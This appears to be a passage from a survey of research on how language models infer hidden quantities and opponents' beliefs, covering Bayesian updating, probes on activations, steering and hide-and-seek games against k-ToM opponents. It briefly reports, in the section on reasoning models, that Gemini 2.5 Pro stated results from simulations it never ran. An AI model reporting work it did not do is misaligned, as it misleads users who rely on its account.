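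Finally, a researcher can give the model the correct posterior and see whether performance improves. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) does this in negotiations. It provides a summary of the exact posterior over the other side's type, and the model still chooses its offers and messages. If the model negotiates much better with the summary, its own inference was lowering its earnings. If not, the model has trouble using the belief, as Gemma 2 did when it received the traveller's preferences.

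### Reasoning models and the strength of evidence

Models from 2025 and 2026 that reason in writing have largely overcome the calculation errors. In Filbry and colleagues' protein task, newer models without reasoning often picked the likeliest class but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning, they set up Bayes' rule correctly, and their remaining errors were slips in arithmetic. A harder version had no exact formula, so it required simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but without access to code it reported results from simulations it had never run. With Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct posterior.

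In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) left more for the model to infer, giving it a set of labelled records and asking for the probability of a positive outcome in a new case. They scored each answer by belief loss, the average payoff lost by taking the best action for the stated probability instead of the best action for the true one. In the earlier game, the trap is worth setting only if the chance of a raise is above 0.60. If the true chance is 0.64, stating 0.70 loses nothing because the player still sets the trap, but stating 0.55 leads the player to take the sure chip and lose about 0.2 chips on average.

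When the records had at most one feature, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning made no errors large enough to change a decision at any of nine thresholds, and neither did Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning. Smaller errors could have gone undetected if they fell between thresholds. With three or five features, belief loss appeared in models that had shown none on the simpler problems.

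At least part of this loss came from a reasonable difference in assumptions. In the true process, the probability depended only on how many features were present, so the correct estimate pooled all records with the same number of features. A model might instead use only records with exactly the same features. When Sun and colleagues calculated the correct answer this second way, belief loss fell in every setting they tested. In Bayesian terms, the models were partly using a different likelihood, which the prompt hadn't ruled out.

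The test closest to ordinary judgement uses real biological experiments. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand et al., 2026), models estimated how likely a hypothesis was, such as that a drug reduces the activity of a particular gene in a particular type of cell. They then saw up to 16 results from related experiments. They had to judge the likelihoods themselves, that is, how strongly each result bore on the hypothesis.

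Unlike Gemma 2 with its travellers, every model became more confident in the right answer as the evidence grew. On average, each model also raised the probability it gave a hypothesis after supporting results and lowered it after opposing ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one about three-quarters of the time. Yet their Brier scores, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, were no better than if they had always answered 50%.

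Part of the problem was the models' low prior. Half of the hypotheses in the test were true, but the models' probabilities were generally too low. A low prior may be sensible outside the test, since most drugs probably don't affect most genes. When Igoe and colleagues told the models to start from 50%, the probabilities matched the outcomes somewhat better, but the models became worse at telling true hypotheses from false ones.

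To study the updates separately from the prior, they measured each one in decibans. The number of decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the Bayes factor, so a raise in the two-type game is worth about 3.7. They then estimated a slope β, the change in the actual odds that a hypothesis was true, also in decibans, for each deciban the model moved. A β of 1 means the updates were the right size, and a β below 1 means they were too large. For example, a model that starts at 50% and moves up by 10 decibans states 91%, but if β is 0.5, such hypotheses are true only 76% of the time.

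Every model overreacted. The smallest value was 0.13, for Qwen3 without reasoning, whose updates were about eight times too large. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did better but still moved too far, even with high reasoning effort. These 2026 models still overreact, as Llama-3.1-70B did at poker, although their updates follow the evidence much better than Llama's did. The outcomes can't show whether a model misjudged how informative each experiment was or judged it correctly and then moved too far. Misjudged likelihoods are the more probable cause, because reasoning models calculate well when the likelihoods are in the prompt. The models differed from experts about which evidence mattered. For instance, all of them gave too little weight to results from drugs that work the same way as the one in question.

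Igoe and colleagues also tested order effects in Qwen3 and in Ibis0, a set of models they trained from it. One version of Ibis0 was biased towards whatever came first by about 1 deciban, enough to turn 50% into 56%. Reasoning in writing reduced this bias by about half a deciban. They also tested whether a supporting and an opposing result together had the same effect as the sum of their separate effects. Qwen3 without reasoning was off by 7.5 decibans. Bayes' rule requires the effects to add up only if the results are independent given the hypothesis. Results from similar experiments may not be, but that is unlikely to explain such a large error.

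Training reduced the overreaction. Two versions of Ibis0 learned to state probabilities through rewards based on the Brier score, and the better one had a β of 0.89, with a margin of error that includes 1. A third version, which outputs a number directly, had the best Brier score but a β of only 0.41, so a good Brier score doesn't guarantee updates of the right size. When Igoe and colleagues trained this version on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, its probabilities stayed on the right scale, but it lost much of its ability to distinguish true hypotheses from false ones. Similar training might teach a model to update less on weak evidence about an opponent, but the model would still need to identify which actions are weak evidence.

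## What a model encodes, what it reports and how it acts

A model can state a poor belief even when its activations contain a better one, and it can then act against both. Sobotka and colleagues compared beliefs decoded from models' activations with the models' stated beliefs and actions, in games where the experimenters knew the hidden facts. They tested three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, whose activations researchers can read and alter.

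In the matrix games, the model and an opponent repeatedly choose between actions A and B at the same time. The prompt gives the payoffs and all past moves, but not the fixed probabilities with which the opponent plays A and B. The poker game is a larger version of Kuhn poker, a simplified one-card game. Three players each get one of 20 numbered cards and bet for up to three rounds. The Chameleon is a party game in which four players see a list of 16 words. Three know which is the secret word, and the fourth, the chameleon, doesn't. Each player gives a one-word clue. The chameleon tries to work out the word from the clues, while the others try to work out who is bluffing. Everyone then votes on who the chameleon is.

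### Decoded beliefs and stated ones

Sobotka and colleagues recorded each model's activations at the last token of the prompt, just before it chose an action. They then fitted a linear probe:

$$\hat b = \mathrm{softmax}(W h + c)$$

Here *h* is the vector of activations, *W* and *c* are the probe's weights and constants, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Each score is a weighted sum of the activations, so the probe can do little computation of its own. The language model's weights stay fixed. The researchers fitted the probes on 65% of the games, used 15% to choose settings, and tested them on the remaining 20%. To get the model's stated beliefs, they gave it the same record and asked it about the hidden quantity.

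Decoded beliefs were more accurate than stated ones for the opponent's action probabilities, an opponent's card, the chameleon's identity, and the game's Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone). Stated beliefs were more accurate only for the secret word in The Chameleon. The researchers decoded that word by comparing the activations with the model's own vectors for the candidate words, rather than by training a probe, so the exception may reflect a weaker decoding method.

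The comparison favours the probes in one respect, because they were trained on up to 2,600 games labelled with the right answers and the models had no such training. In the matrix games, the experimenters drew each opponent's probability of playing A uniformly, so add-one smoothing suits these opponents well, and a probe can learn to smooth from its training data. The models sometimes answered with fractions such as 4/6, which looks like the raw frequency. After a short record that estimate is too extreme, even if the model counted perfectly. Some of the gap may therefore come from what the probe learned about how the experimenters chose the opponents.

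This explanation works less well for the opponent's type. The control on raw game records showed that simple counting almost suffices for the opponent's action probabilities but not for the type or the equilibrium, because the meaning of a move depends on the two candidate types. If the first type plays A 28% of the time and the second 63%, an A is evidence for the second type, but if the rates are swapped, it is evidence for the first. A weighted sum of moves and rates can't capture this dependence. The probe on Llama's activations still identified the type well above chance, so the network had already combined the moves with the rates.

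Another check measured how many bits it takes to transmit the correct types to someone who already has the activations. This method penalises a probe that needs a lot of data to become accurate. Activations from early layers didn't reduce the number of bits, but those from later layers reduced it by a factor of 1.85 in Llama, 1.82 in Qwen3 and 1.20 in gpt-oss, so the information emerges partway through the network. Decoded beliefs also outperformed stated ones in most comparisons using versions of Qwen3 trained only to predict text, so instruction tuning isn't the main cause of the gap.

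### Inferences that take several steps

The models did worse when identifying the opponent's type took more steps. In the simplest version, the prompt gave each type's probability of playing A, and probes identified the type in more than 75% of games for the larger models. In a harder version, rounds were red or blue and each type had a different probability for each colour, and accuracy fell below 65%. In the last version, the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, so the model first had to derive the equilibrium strategies. Accuracy fell further or levelled off, in some cases close to the 50% expected from guessing. The models' stated beliefs also became less accurate, as did a nonlinear probe with two hidden layers, so the decline isn't just a result of using a linear probe.

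The colour version exposes a real weakness in the models, because a Bayesian would often find it easier than the simplest version. In the study's example prompt, one type plays A in 82% of red rounds and the other in 5%, so a few red rounds are nearly decisive. The payoff version is harder to judge because the two types behave more alike. Under the equilibrium strategies in its example prompt, they play A about 51% and 70% of the time. After 15 rounds, even an exact Bayesian would identify the type in only about 78% of games, compared with 92% for the example with rates of 28% and 63%. Comparing the probes with an exact Bayesian in each version would show how much of the decline comes from the models.

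### Updating over a long game

To calculate the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC), Sobotka and colleagues start from the change in a model's log odds. For two hypotheses *z* and *z′*, the observed update after round *t* is

$$\hat\Delta_t = \log \frac{\hat b_t(z)}{\hat b_t(z')} - \log \frac{\hat b_{t-1}(z)}{\hat b_{t-1}(z')}$$

Bayes' rule requires this change to equal the log likelihood ratio of the new observation *o*:

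$$\Lambda_t = \log \frac{P(o_t \mid z)}{P(o_t \mid z')}$$

The BCC for a round is the correlation between the observed and required updates across many games.

Suppose the first type of opponent plays A 28% of the time and the second type 63%, and the opponent plays A. The required update towards the second type is ln(0.63/0.28), or 0.81, which takes a belief of 0.50 to 0.69. If the decoded belief rises only to 0.60, the observed update is 0.41, about half the required size. After a B, the required update is ln(0.37/0.72), or −0.67. A model whose updates were always half the required size would still have a BCC of 1, since correlation does not depend on scale. Sobotka and colleagues therefore also report the slope of the line relating observed updates to required ones, which would be 0.5 for such a model.

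In the early rounds, decoded beliefs had a substantially higher BCC than stated ones, but both BCCs declined as the games went on. The BCC of decoded beliefs fell below half its initial value by round 10 of the matrix games and by the third turn of the other two games. In the matrix games, Llama's slope was about 1 at first and later fell below 1, so its decoded beliefs came to underreact to new moves, whereas many stated beliefs overreacted. This underreaction resembles the formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to persona examples, in which each further example counts for less.

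The probe may cause part of the decline. In log odds, moving from 0.98 to 0.99 is as large a change as moving from 0.50 to 0.67. But distinguishing 0.98 from 0.99 barely lowers a probe's training loss, so its estimates are probably noisy when the evidence is already strong, as it often is late in a game. Applying the same procedure to a network known to update correctly would show how large this effect is.

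The activations also don't represent all moves equally well. After 15 rounds, probes on Llama needed the least training to decode the opponent's first and latest moves, and the most to decode moves in the middle. A Bayesian facing a fixed strategy would give all the moves the same weight. Sobotka and colleagues warn that an opponent could exploit this pattern by cooperating at the start and end and defecting in between. They didn't test that, and a move that is easier to decode doesn't necessarily influence the model's behavior more.

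### Belief geometry in small networks

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer on sequences from a hidden Markov model with three states, so they could calculate the exact posterior over the current state after every possible sequence. When an observer with belief η sees token *x*, the new belief is

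$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

For each pair of states, the matrix *T*⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of emitting *x* and moving from the first state to the second. The denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one. Suppose an opponent raises 70% of the time in an aggressive mood and 30% of the time in a cautious one, with a 10% chance of switching moods after each hand. If the two moods are equally likely at first, seeing a raise increases the probability of the aggressive mood to 0.70, and the possible switch lowers it to 0.66 for the next hand.

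With three states, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The beliefs that can arise from this process form a fractal inside the triangle. A linear regression from the network's 64 activation dimensions to the correct beliefs reproduced the fractal closely, even when fitted on a fifth of the data and tested on the rest. When the researchers randomly reassigned the beliefs to different sequences, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, so the pattern wasn't an artefact of fitting.

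In another process, many different beliefs led to the same forecast of the next token. Distances between the beliefs recovered from the network closely matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² of 0.95) but only weakly matched distances between next-token forecasts (R² of 0.31). The network therefore kept information that it didn't need for its next forecast. This information was spread over several layers, and the researchers found it only when they combined all of those layers.

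Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how such a network arrives at these beliefs. Bayes' rule updates them one observation at a time, while attention processes all earlier tokens in parallel. In the networks they studied, attention added a separate correction for each earlier token, and the corrections faded with distance. In the example with moods, a raise in the latest hand adds 0.16 to the initial 0.50, and a raise in the hand before adds 0.13. The sum is 0.79, but Bayes' rule gives 0.76. After five raises the sum would be 1.04, which is too large to be a probability. The activations just after attention deviated from the exact beliefs as this account predicts, and the next layer brought them close to the exact beliefs.

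If several hidden variables matter at once, a network could track every combination of them or each one separately. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent hidden processes into a single stream of tokens. Tracking every combination would take 242 dimensions, and tracking each process separately would take 10. The trained networks used about 10. Even when the processes weren't fully separable, networks first learned separate beliefs, which made them somewhat less accurate. They added dimensions only later in training.

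That shortcut could interfere with explaining away. In the poker example, seeing a strong hand lowered the probability of an aggressive style from 0.77 back to 0.50. A network that stored separate probabilities for style and cards would not encode the link between them, so its estimate would stay at 0.77. The experiments used artificial sequences, so they don't show whether large language models make this mistake.

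### From artificial sequences to language and poker

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write ordinary-looking text while steering it along one of eight unrelated directions in its activations. The directions were arranged in a ring, and about every 20 tokens the active direction changed to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a smaller transformer from scratch on this text. Probes on the smaller network identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for exact Bayesian inference using knowledge of how the text was made and 12.5% for guessing.

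Most of this success comes from recognising what the current text is like. Inference from the previous state, which requires learning how the hidden variable changes, adds a little. A comparison network learned from text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven. On the ring text, probes on this network still identified the direction about 52% of the time and explained 41% of the variance in the exact posterior. Probes on the network trained on the ring explained 49%. The two networks performed the same on the stretch of each document before the first change, where knowing the ring doesn't help.

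The evidence from a full-sized language model is weaker. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features arranged like the triangle of beliefs, without knowing in advance what the hidden variables might be. Of 13 candidate groups, five predicted the model's next tokens better as a mixture than through any single feature. Only one of those five also scored highest when Levinson used it to steer the model. That group seemed to represent whether a text was in the first, second or third person. The steering scores of randomly assembled groups overlapped with those of most real candidates, and Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

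Networks trained on games give another kind of evidence. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a model the size of GPT-2 on more than two million computer-generated hands of Texas Hold'em. A linear probe identified the category of a player's hand, such as a pair, with about 80% accuracy, and a nonlinear probe did so with about 98%. A nonlinear probe's estimates of a player's chance of winning correlated at 0.59 with estimates from simulations.

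This has limited relevance to opponent inference. The category of a hand follows directly from cards in the text, so it isn't hidden from the network. A nonlinear probe might also compute the category from the encoded cards, even if the network does not. The chance of winning does depend on the opponents' hidden cards, but a player can estimate it fairly well from their own cards and the shared ones. Both kinds of information were strongest in the early layers, close to the input. Kamel and colleagues didn't test whether the network's estimate of an opponent's cards changes with the opponent's bets, which reading an opponent would require.

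### From decodable to used

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found networks that encode information that their output barely depends on. They trained small transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could decode how many brackets were open at each point, but in the harder versions of the task, removing the activation directions that carried this number didn't reduce accuracy. Blocking attention to the matching opening bracket, however, lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points. Other interventions suggested that some of the decodable directions help attention find the right bracket, so calling them unused would be too strong.

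A probe can also succeed by detecting a quantity related to the one it is meant to measure. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, studied two-digit addition and multiplication in three language models. They could decode most of the arithmetic quantities. For each one, they tested whether its activations formed a recognisable shape, whether that shape survived the removal of related quantities, and whether the model's answer depended on it. Only 46 of 1,330 cases passed every test, though the thresholds were strict and some failures were inevitable because one arithmetic quantity often determines another. The same problem still arises when probing for a model's view of an opponent. A probe for "aggressive" could be detecting "has raised often", and the two would differ only when the opponent had been dealt many strong hands.

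Sobotka and colleagues used steering to test whether the models used the encoded beliefs to choose actions. They added a multiple of the probe's weights *w* to the activations, so that *h* became *h* + α*w*, and compared the model's action probabilities with those in a game where the new belief was true. For example, they steered a model playing poker towards the belief that its opponent held a higher card, and checked whether it then played as it did against an opponent who really held one. In the matrix games, steering moved the models' play closer to this target in about 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. In poker, gpt-oss stayed around chance. Steering also had no reliable effect in The Chameleon, where they had no trained probe to take a direction from.

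So the decoded directions have some influence on play in the matrix games. The 70% figure measures how often play moved in the right direction, not how far. It is also unclear whether the influence is weak because the models make little use of their beliefs or because the steering was crude. *The Shape of Beliefs* gives reason to suspect the steering. In that paper, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve. The model's forecasts came to match the bell curve, and its activations for different averages lay along a curved path. Steering in a straight line from an average of 300 towards 700 moved the forecast to 500 but also made it much too spread out. Steering along the curved path largely avoided this.

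Sarfati and colleagues also found that the best direction for reading a quantity from the activations can differ from the direction in which the activations move when that quantity changes. Sobotka and colleagues steered with the readout direction, while Bigelow and colleagues used differences between average activations and got large, predictable effects on personas. Repeating the matrix games with steering based on such differences, or along a curve, would show how much of the weak effect comes from the steering method.

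In a simpler task, decoded beliefs, stated beliefs and steering gave consistent results. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had a model rate a story after each sentence for happiness, sadness and four other emotions. Probes on activations from prompts containing only the story predicted the ratings the model gave when asked. Steering towards an emotion shifted the ratings. The information behind the ratings was therefore present before the model was asked for them. Evidence of this kind could show whether a prompt exposes an inference about an opponent or causes one. However, the probes were trained to predict the ratings, which partly explains the agreement. Stories also have no correct rating, so the result can't show that the model's beliefs were accurate.

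Whether a decoded estimate counts as a "belief" depends partly on how the term is defined. Sobotka and colleagues use it for the most accurate estimate that a linear probe can extract when the model chooses its action, whether or not the model uses that estimate. They argue that every part of a transformer that reads the activations begins with a linear operation, so anything a linear probe can extract is also available to the model. But availability is a weak requirement, and Tsvilodub and colleagues also require that a belief cause the choice. The steering results give only partial support for beliefs in this stricter sense in the matrix games, and none in The Chameleon.

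### Payoffs the models missed

Sobotka and colleagues reply that their main result doesn't depend on what the probe's direction means inside the network. For each matrix game, they calculated the best response to the decoded belief,

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{a'} \hat b(a')\, u(a, a')$$

where *u*(*a*, *a′*) is the model's payoff when it plays *a* and the opponent plays *a′*. They compared the expected payoff of this action with that of the model's own play. The best response did better in about 95% of games. This comparison alters nothing inside the network, and the models also earned less than they could have by responding to their stated beliefs, for which no probe is needed.

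The 95% figure counts even tiny gains, such as the gain from always choosing the better action instead of choosing it with 99% probability, so the size of the loss is more informative. Llama's play achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random choice. Best responses to its decoded beliefs would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap.

The reply is correct, but the payoff result is weaker evidence about beliefs than it seems. The researchers drew each payoff at random between 0 and 10, so in half of the games one action earns more whatever the opponent does. In the study's example prompt, B earns 9.6 instead of 4.2 if the opponent plays A, and 7.9 instead of 4.4 if the opponent plays B, so a player needs no belief about the opponent to choose B. If the opponents' probabilities are also drawn uniformly, as in the study's probing games, a player who ignores the record and assumes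 that the opponent plays A half the time would do far better than Llama.

| How the player chooses | Share of the possible improvement over random play |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B's own play | 34% |
| Best response to an assumed 50% chance of A | about 87% |
| Best response to Llama's decoded belief | 98% |
| Best response to the opponent's true strategy | 100% |

Most of Llama's shortfall therefore comes from failing to choose the action with the better payoffs, and only a small part could come from ignoring what it had inferred about the opponent. Games in which the best action depends on the opponent's strategy would better test whether the model uses its belief.

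One cause of the shortfall is Llama's preference for the letter A. Llama often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best response to the decoded belief, but when B was best, B's probability was lower and varied widely. The preference followed the letter even when the prompt listed B first, so it wasn't simply a preference for the first option.

The researchers also wrote the decoded belief into the prompt. This changed the models' action probabilities considerably and reduced their preference for A, but it didn't reliably raise payoffs. Gemma 2 likewise gained almost nothing when its prompt contained the correct posterior over a traveller's preferences. The matrix-game result is less surprising, since a better belief can add little for a player who isn't comparing the payoffs properly.

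In another result, the models seem to play well without accurate beliefs about the opponent. When the prompt described the opponent's two types only by their payoffs, the type was hardest to decode, yet Llama chose a best response in 94% of games and Qwen3 in 86%. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have acted directly on past moves and payoffs, without first inferring the type. The design of the games may also have raised the scores. In the example prompt for this version, both types of opponent play an equilibrium strategy that gives the model the same expected payoff from A and B. If many games were like this, almost any choice would be a best response, and the high scores would be weak evidence of how the model chose.

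### Newer models

Sobotka and colleagues also tested the stated beliefs and the actions of three closed models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, which came out between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned in writing before they answered, while GPT-5.4 mini answered immediately.

Written reasoning made stated beliefs much more accurate in almost every game. GPT-5.4 mini got worse at identifying the opponent's type as the number of steps grew, as the open models had. The two reasoning models did better with red and blue rounds than in the simplest version. A Bayesian should too, because the extra pair of probabilities gives another chance to tell the types apart. Their BCC still fell during a game, but more slowly. Since these scores come from stated beliefs, noise in a probe can't explain the fall.

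The reasoning models also mostly lost the preference for a particular letter, while GPT-5.4 mini favoured B. Claude Sonnet 4.6's written reasoning stated a belief about the opponent's strategy before the model chose. Stating the belief may have helped, although reasoning also lets a model compare the payoffs.

GPT-5.4 mini came close to the best possible payoffs in the two-action games. Best responses to its own stated beliefs would have raised its expected payoff in only 8.5% of them, compared with 28.1% of the three-action games. Sobotka and colleagues conclude that the gap between belief and action reopens in more complex games. The games also differ in how often a player has an action that is best whatever the opponent does. With random payoffs, this happens in half of games where both players have two actions, but in only one in nine where both have three. Choosing well in the three-action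 games therefore depends more on what the model has inferred about its opponent, so they better test whether it acts on that inference.

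## Inferring an opponent that adapts

The opponents in Sobotka and colleagues' matrix games kept the same action probabilities throughout, but many real opponents learn as they play. A poker player who notices that someone folds to every large bet will bluff more, so that player's earlier hands will no longer describe how they play.

In a game of hide-and-seek with two places, left and right, the seeker wins a point by searching where the hider is and loses a point otherwise. Suppose the hider always picks the place the seeker has searched less often, choosing at random when the counts are equal. If the seeker searches left in the first three rounds, the hider goes right in rounds 2, 3 and 4. The seeker notices the pattern, switches to the right and wins rounds 4, 5 and 6. But if the seeker keeps searching right, by round 8 it has searched right more often than left, so the hider moves to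 the left.

The hidden state here is the pair of counts, which changes every round, so the hider has no fixed rate for the seeker to estimate. The counts also describe the seeker, so to predict the hider, the seeker has to work out what the hider expects it to do. The seeker's own moves also produce part of the evidence. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) describes the same difficulty in a game with stones, where a player can test a strategy only by using it, which also shows it to the opponent. Past wins can therefore overstate the chance of winning the next game.

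Bayes' rule still applies, but the hypotheses must be rules for learning instead of fixed rates. If *k* is a candidate rule and *h* is the record of both players' moves before round *t*, the likelihood of the opponent's actions is

$$P(a_1, \dots, a_n \mid k) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(a_t \mid k, h_t)$$

When two candidates for the opponent's rule are compared, the probabilities of the player's own moves cancel, because the player chose those moves without knowing which rule was true. However, the moves still affect how much the opponent's replies reveal, because they determine which situations come up.

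A seeker who knows the rule in the example can win 75% of rounds on average by searching the less-searched place when the counts differ and choosing at random when they are equal. But the hider goes left about half the time, so a forecast based on how often it has gone left would stay near 0.50 and miss the pattern. The convergence result for fixed strategies doesn't help with such an opponent. Neither do methods like the one in *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026), which fits a mixture of known playing styles to the record and assumes that the mixture never changes.

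A player can also choose moves partly to influence what the opponent learns. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts work from 2018 on LOLA, a training method in which each agent accounts for how its actions will change the other agent's next update.

### Opponents with beliefs about beliefs

To test inference about a learning opponent, researchers need an opponent whose beliefs they can calculate. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, defined a family of such opponents called *k*-ToM. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others, and *k* is the number of layers of belief that the opponent considers.

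A 0-ToM agent doesn't ask why the player acts as they do. It assumes that the player has some tendency to choose left, which may drift, and keeps an estimate μ of the log odds with an uncertainty Σ. After each move *a*, which is 1 for left and 0 for right, it updates both:

$$\mu_t = \mu_{t-1} + \Sigma_t\,\big(a_t - s(\mu_{t-1})\big), \qquad \frac{1}{\Sigma_t} = \frac{1}{\Sigma_{t-1} + \sigma} + s(\mu_{t-1})\big(1 - s(\mu_{t-1})\big)$$

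Here *s* turns log odds into a probability, and σ is the volatility, the amount of drift the agent expects. If μ starts at 0 and Σ + σ is 1, one search on the left makes Σ 0.8 and μ 0.4, which raises the predicted probability of another left from 0.50 to 0.60. The volatility keeps Σ from shrinking to zero, so recent moves always count for more than older ones, much as in the decaying counts fitted to coin flips.

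A 1-ToM agent assumes that the player is a 0-ToM agent who is tracking *its* moves. It uses the player's choices to infer what the player expects, and acts on that. A 2-ToM agent assumes that the player is either 0-ToM or 1-ToM and has to infer which. The table shows where hiders of each order would hide if they always took the better option, assuming the 2-ToM hider has already concluded that the seeker is 1-ToM.

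| Record so far | 0-ToM hider | 1-ToM hider | 2-ToM hider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker mostly searched left, hider mostly hid right | right | left | left |
| Seeker mostly searched left, hider mostly hid left | right | right | left |

In the first row, the 0-ToM hider expects another search on the left, so it hides on the right. The 1-ToM hider reasons that the seeker has seen it hide on the right and will search there, so it hides on the left. The 2-ToM hider reasons that the seeker expects a 0-ToM hider and will therefore search on the right, so it also hides on the left. In each row, two of the three hiders make the same choice, so a seeker has to see both situations to tell all three apart. Real k-ToM agents also choose with some randomness, so telling them apart takes longer.

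Devaine and colleagues simulated games between agents of orders 0 to 4. In hide-and-seek, the higher-order agent won on average. A 0-ToM agent was almost always wrong about a 1-ToM agent's next move, which is far worse than guessing. The advantage shrank as the gap between the orders grew, because a higher-order agent has more hidden quantities to estimate from the same moves. In a cooperative game, though, agents could predict higher-order partners quite well. *The Social Bayesian Brain*, an experiment with people, used hide-and-seek partly because higher-order agents do better in it.

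By definition, a k-ToM agent assumes that its opponent is of a lower order. When two agents of the same order (2 or above) played hide-and-seek, each almost always inferred that the other was exactly one order below it. This is another failure of coverage, because each agent's prior excluded the opponent's actual order.

### Payoffs, forecasts and belief reports

In *Beyond Successful Play*, Hanbo Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had language models play hide-and-seek against k-ToM agents and three simpler opponents. One chose at random with a bias towards one action, one learned from its rewards, and one repeated its move after a win and switched after a loss. The models received the rules and the full record of play, but not the opponent's type. They played 20 matches of 50 rounds in each condition, winning or losing one point per round.

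Because the opponents were programs, the researchers knew two hidden quantities in every round: *q*, the probability that the opponent would choose a given action, and *b*, the opponent's belief about how likely the model was to choose that action. They could therefore score a model's payoff, its forecast of *q* and its report of *b* separately. They scored forecasts and reports by mean squared error, so an answer of 0.7 when the true value is 0.5 has a squared error of 0.04.

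In live play, the model gave only an action under some prompts. Under others, it gave structured output, stating the opponent's likely strategy and next action, the best reply, and then its own choice. Against the 2-ToM opponent, structured output raised GPT-5.4's score as hider by 9.0 points per match (95% interval 3.9 to 14.1), equivalent to 4 or 5 more wins in 50 rounds. As seeker, GPT-5.4 gained only 1.7 points, and the interval included zero.

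When Qwen2.5-32B played against the opponent that switched after a loss, structured output lowered its score by 26.8 points as seeker and 31.9 as hider, the latter equal to about 16 fewer wins per match. Part of the difference may come from the test itself, because the two conditions were run separately and one structured prompt for hiders wrongly called the opponent's move a "hiding action". Larger models and more reasoning effort didn't consistently help either. Against the 2-ToM opponent, Qwen2.5-72B lost more points than Qwen2.5-3B in both roles.

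The structured answers show that a prediction can fail to help because the model picks the wrong reply to it. In a separate set of matches, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B always chose the action it had just named as best. But that action was the right reply to its own prediction in only 39% of rounds as seeker, compared with 96% as hider. A seeker should match the opponent's action and a hider should avoid it, so the model seems to have usually named the opposite of the predicted action in both roles.

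### Winning without inferring anything

Even a high score would be weak evidence that a model had inferred its opponent's beliefs. In a game with two actions, all forecasts on the same side of 0.5 lead to the same move. Suppose the hider goes left with probability 0.55. A seeker who forecasts 0.51 and one who forecasts 0.99 both search left and earn an average of 0.10 points per round, although the second forecast is off by 0.44. A seeker who forecasts 0.49 is off by 0.06 but searches right and loses an average of 0.10 points per round.

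A player can also win by a fixed habit. Against an opponent that repeats its choice after a win and switches after a loss, alternating left and right wins every round after the first, in either role. For example, a seeker who has just searched left will find the hider on the right next, because a hider found on the left moves and a hider already on the right stays. With the action-only prompt, Qwen2.5-72B scored 48 in all 20 matches in one condition against this opponent, with 49 wins and one loss in each. Alternating from the start and losing the first round would produce that score. If Qwen2.5-32B had the same habit, asking it to analyse the opponent may have lowered its score by breaking the habit.

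In training results too, better play did not always come with accurate forecasts. Xie, Zhao and Wilson trained Qwen2.5-7B on the best replies to opponents' actual moves. Against the 2-ToM opponent, its average score per match rose from −13.5 to 2.3 points as seeker and from −14.4 to −1.2 as hider. A version trained to give structured answers also played better in both roles, but its forecasts on six recorded games had an error of 0.131, compared with 0.052 for always answering 0.5. Its reports of the opponent's belief were also less accurate than a constant answer. The sample was small, and the researchers took the forecasts from the model's probabilities for two digits, which may be a poor measure of what it had learned.

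Reinforcement learning had a similar result. One version of the model learned to give structured answers whose parts agreed with one another more than 99% of the time. But its forecasts were still worse than a constant forecast, so it was replying consistently to bad predictions.

### Inferring a belief and using one

To find out where GPT-5.4 had difficulty, Xie, Zhao and Wilson gave it records of finished rounds, so its answers couldn't affect what came next. They had it reason in writing at a medium setting, whereas in live play it had answered without reasoning.

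When the prompt contained the opponent's exact update rules, GPT-5.4 updated the opponent's state each round and calculated the probability of the opponent's next action. Its answer was within 0.001 of the true value in 52 of 54 cases, so it could do the arithmetic, which involves 37 numbers for a 2-ToM opponent.

GPT-5.4 did much worse without the rules or the opponent's type. In 24 games of ten rounds, its reports of the opponent's belief had an error of 0.027, compared with 0.013 for a constant guess. A constant guess does well here because the opponent's expectations are rarely far from 0.5 after a few rounds. Reports could track the true belief and still have a larger error than the constant if they exaggerated every change. Asking for the belief before the forecast changed the forecast's error only from 0.064 to 0.059, a difference that chance could explain. A predictor trained on other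 games reached 0.019 from the same records, so the records contained much more information about the opponent than GPT-5.4 extracted, although the predictor had the advantage of having learned what these opponents are like.

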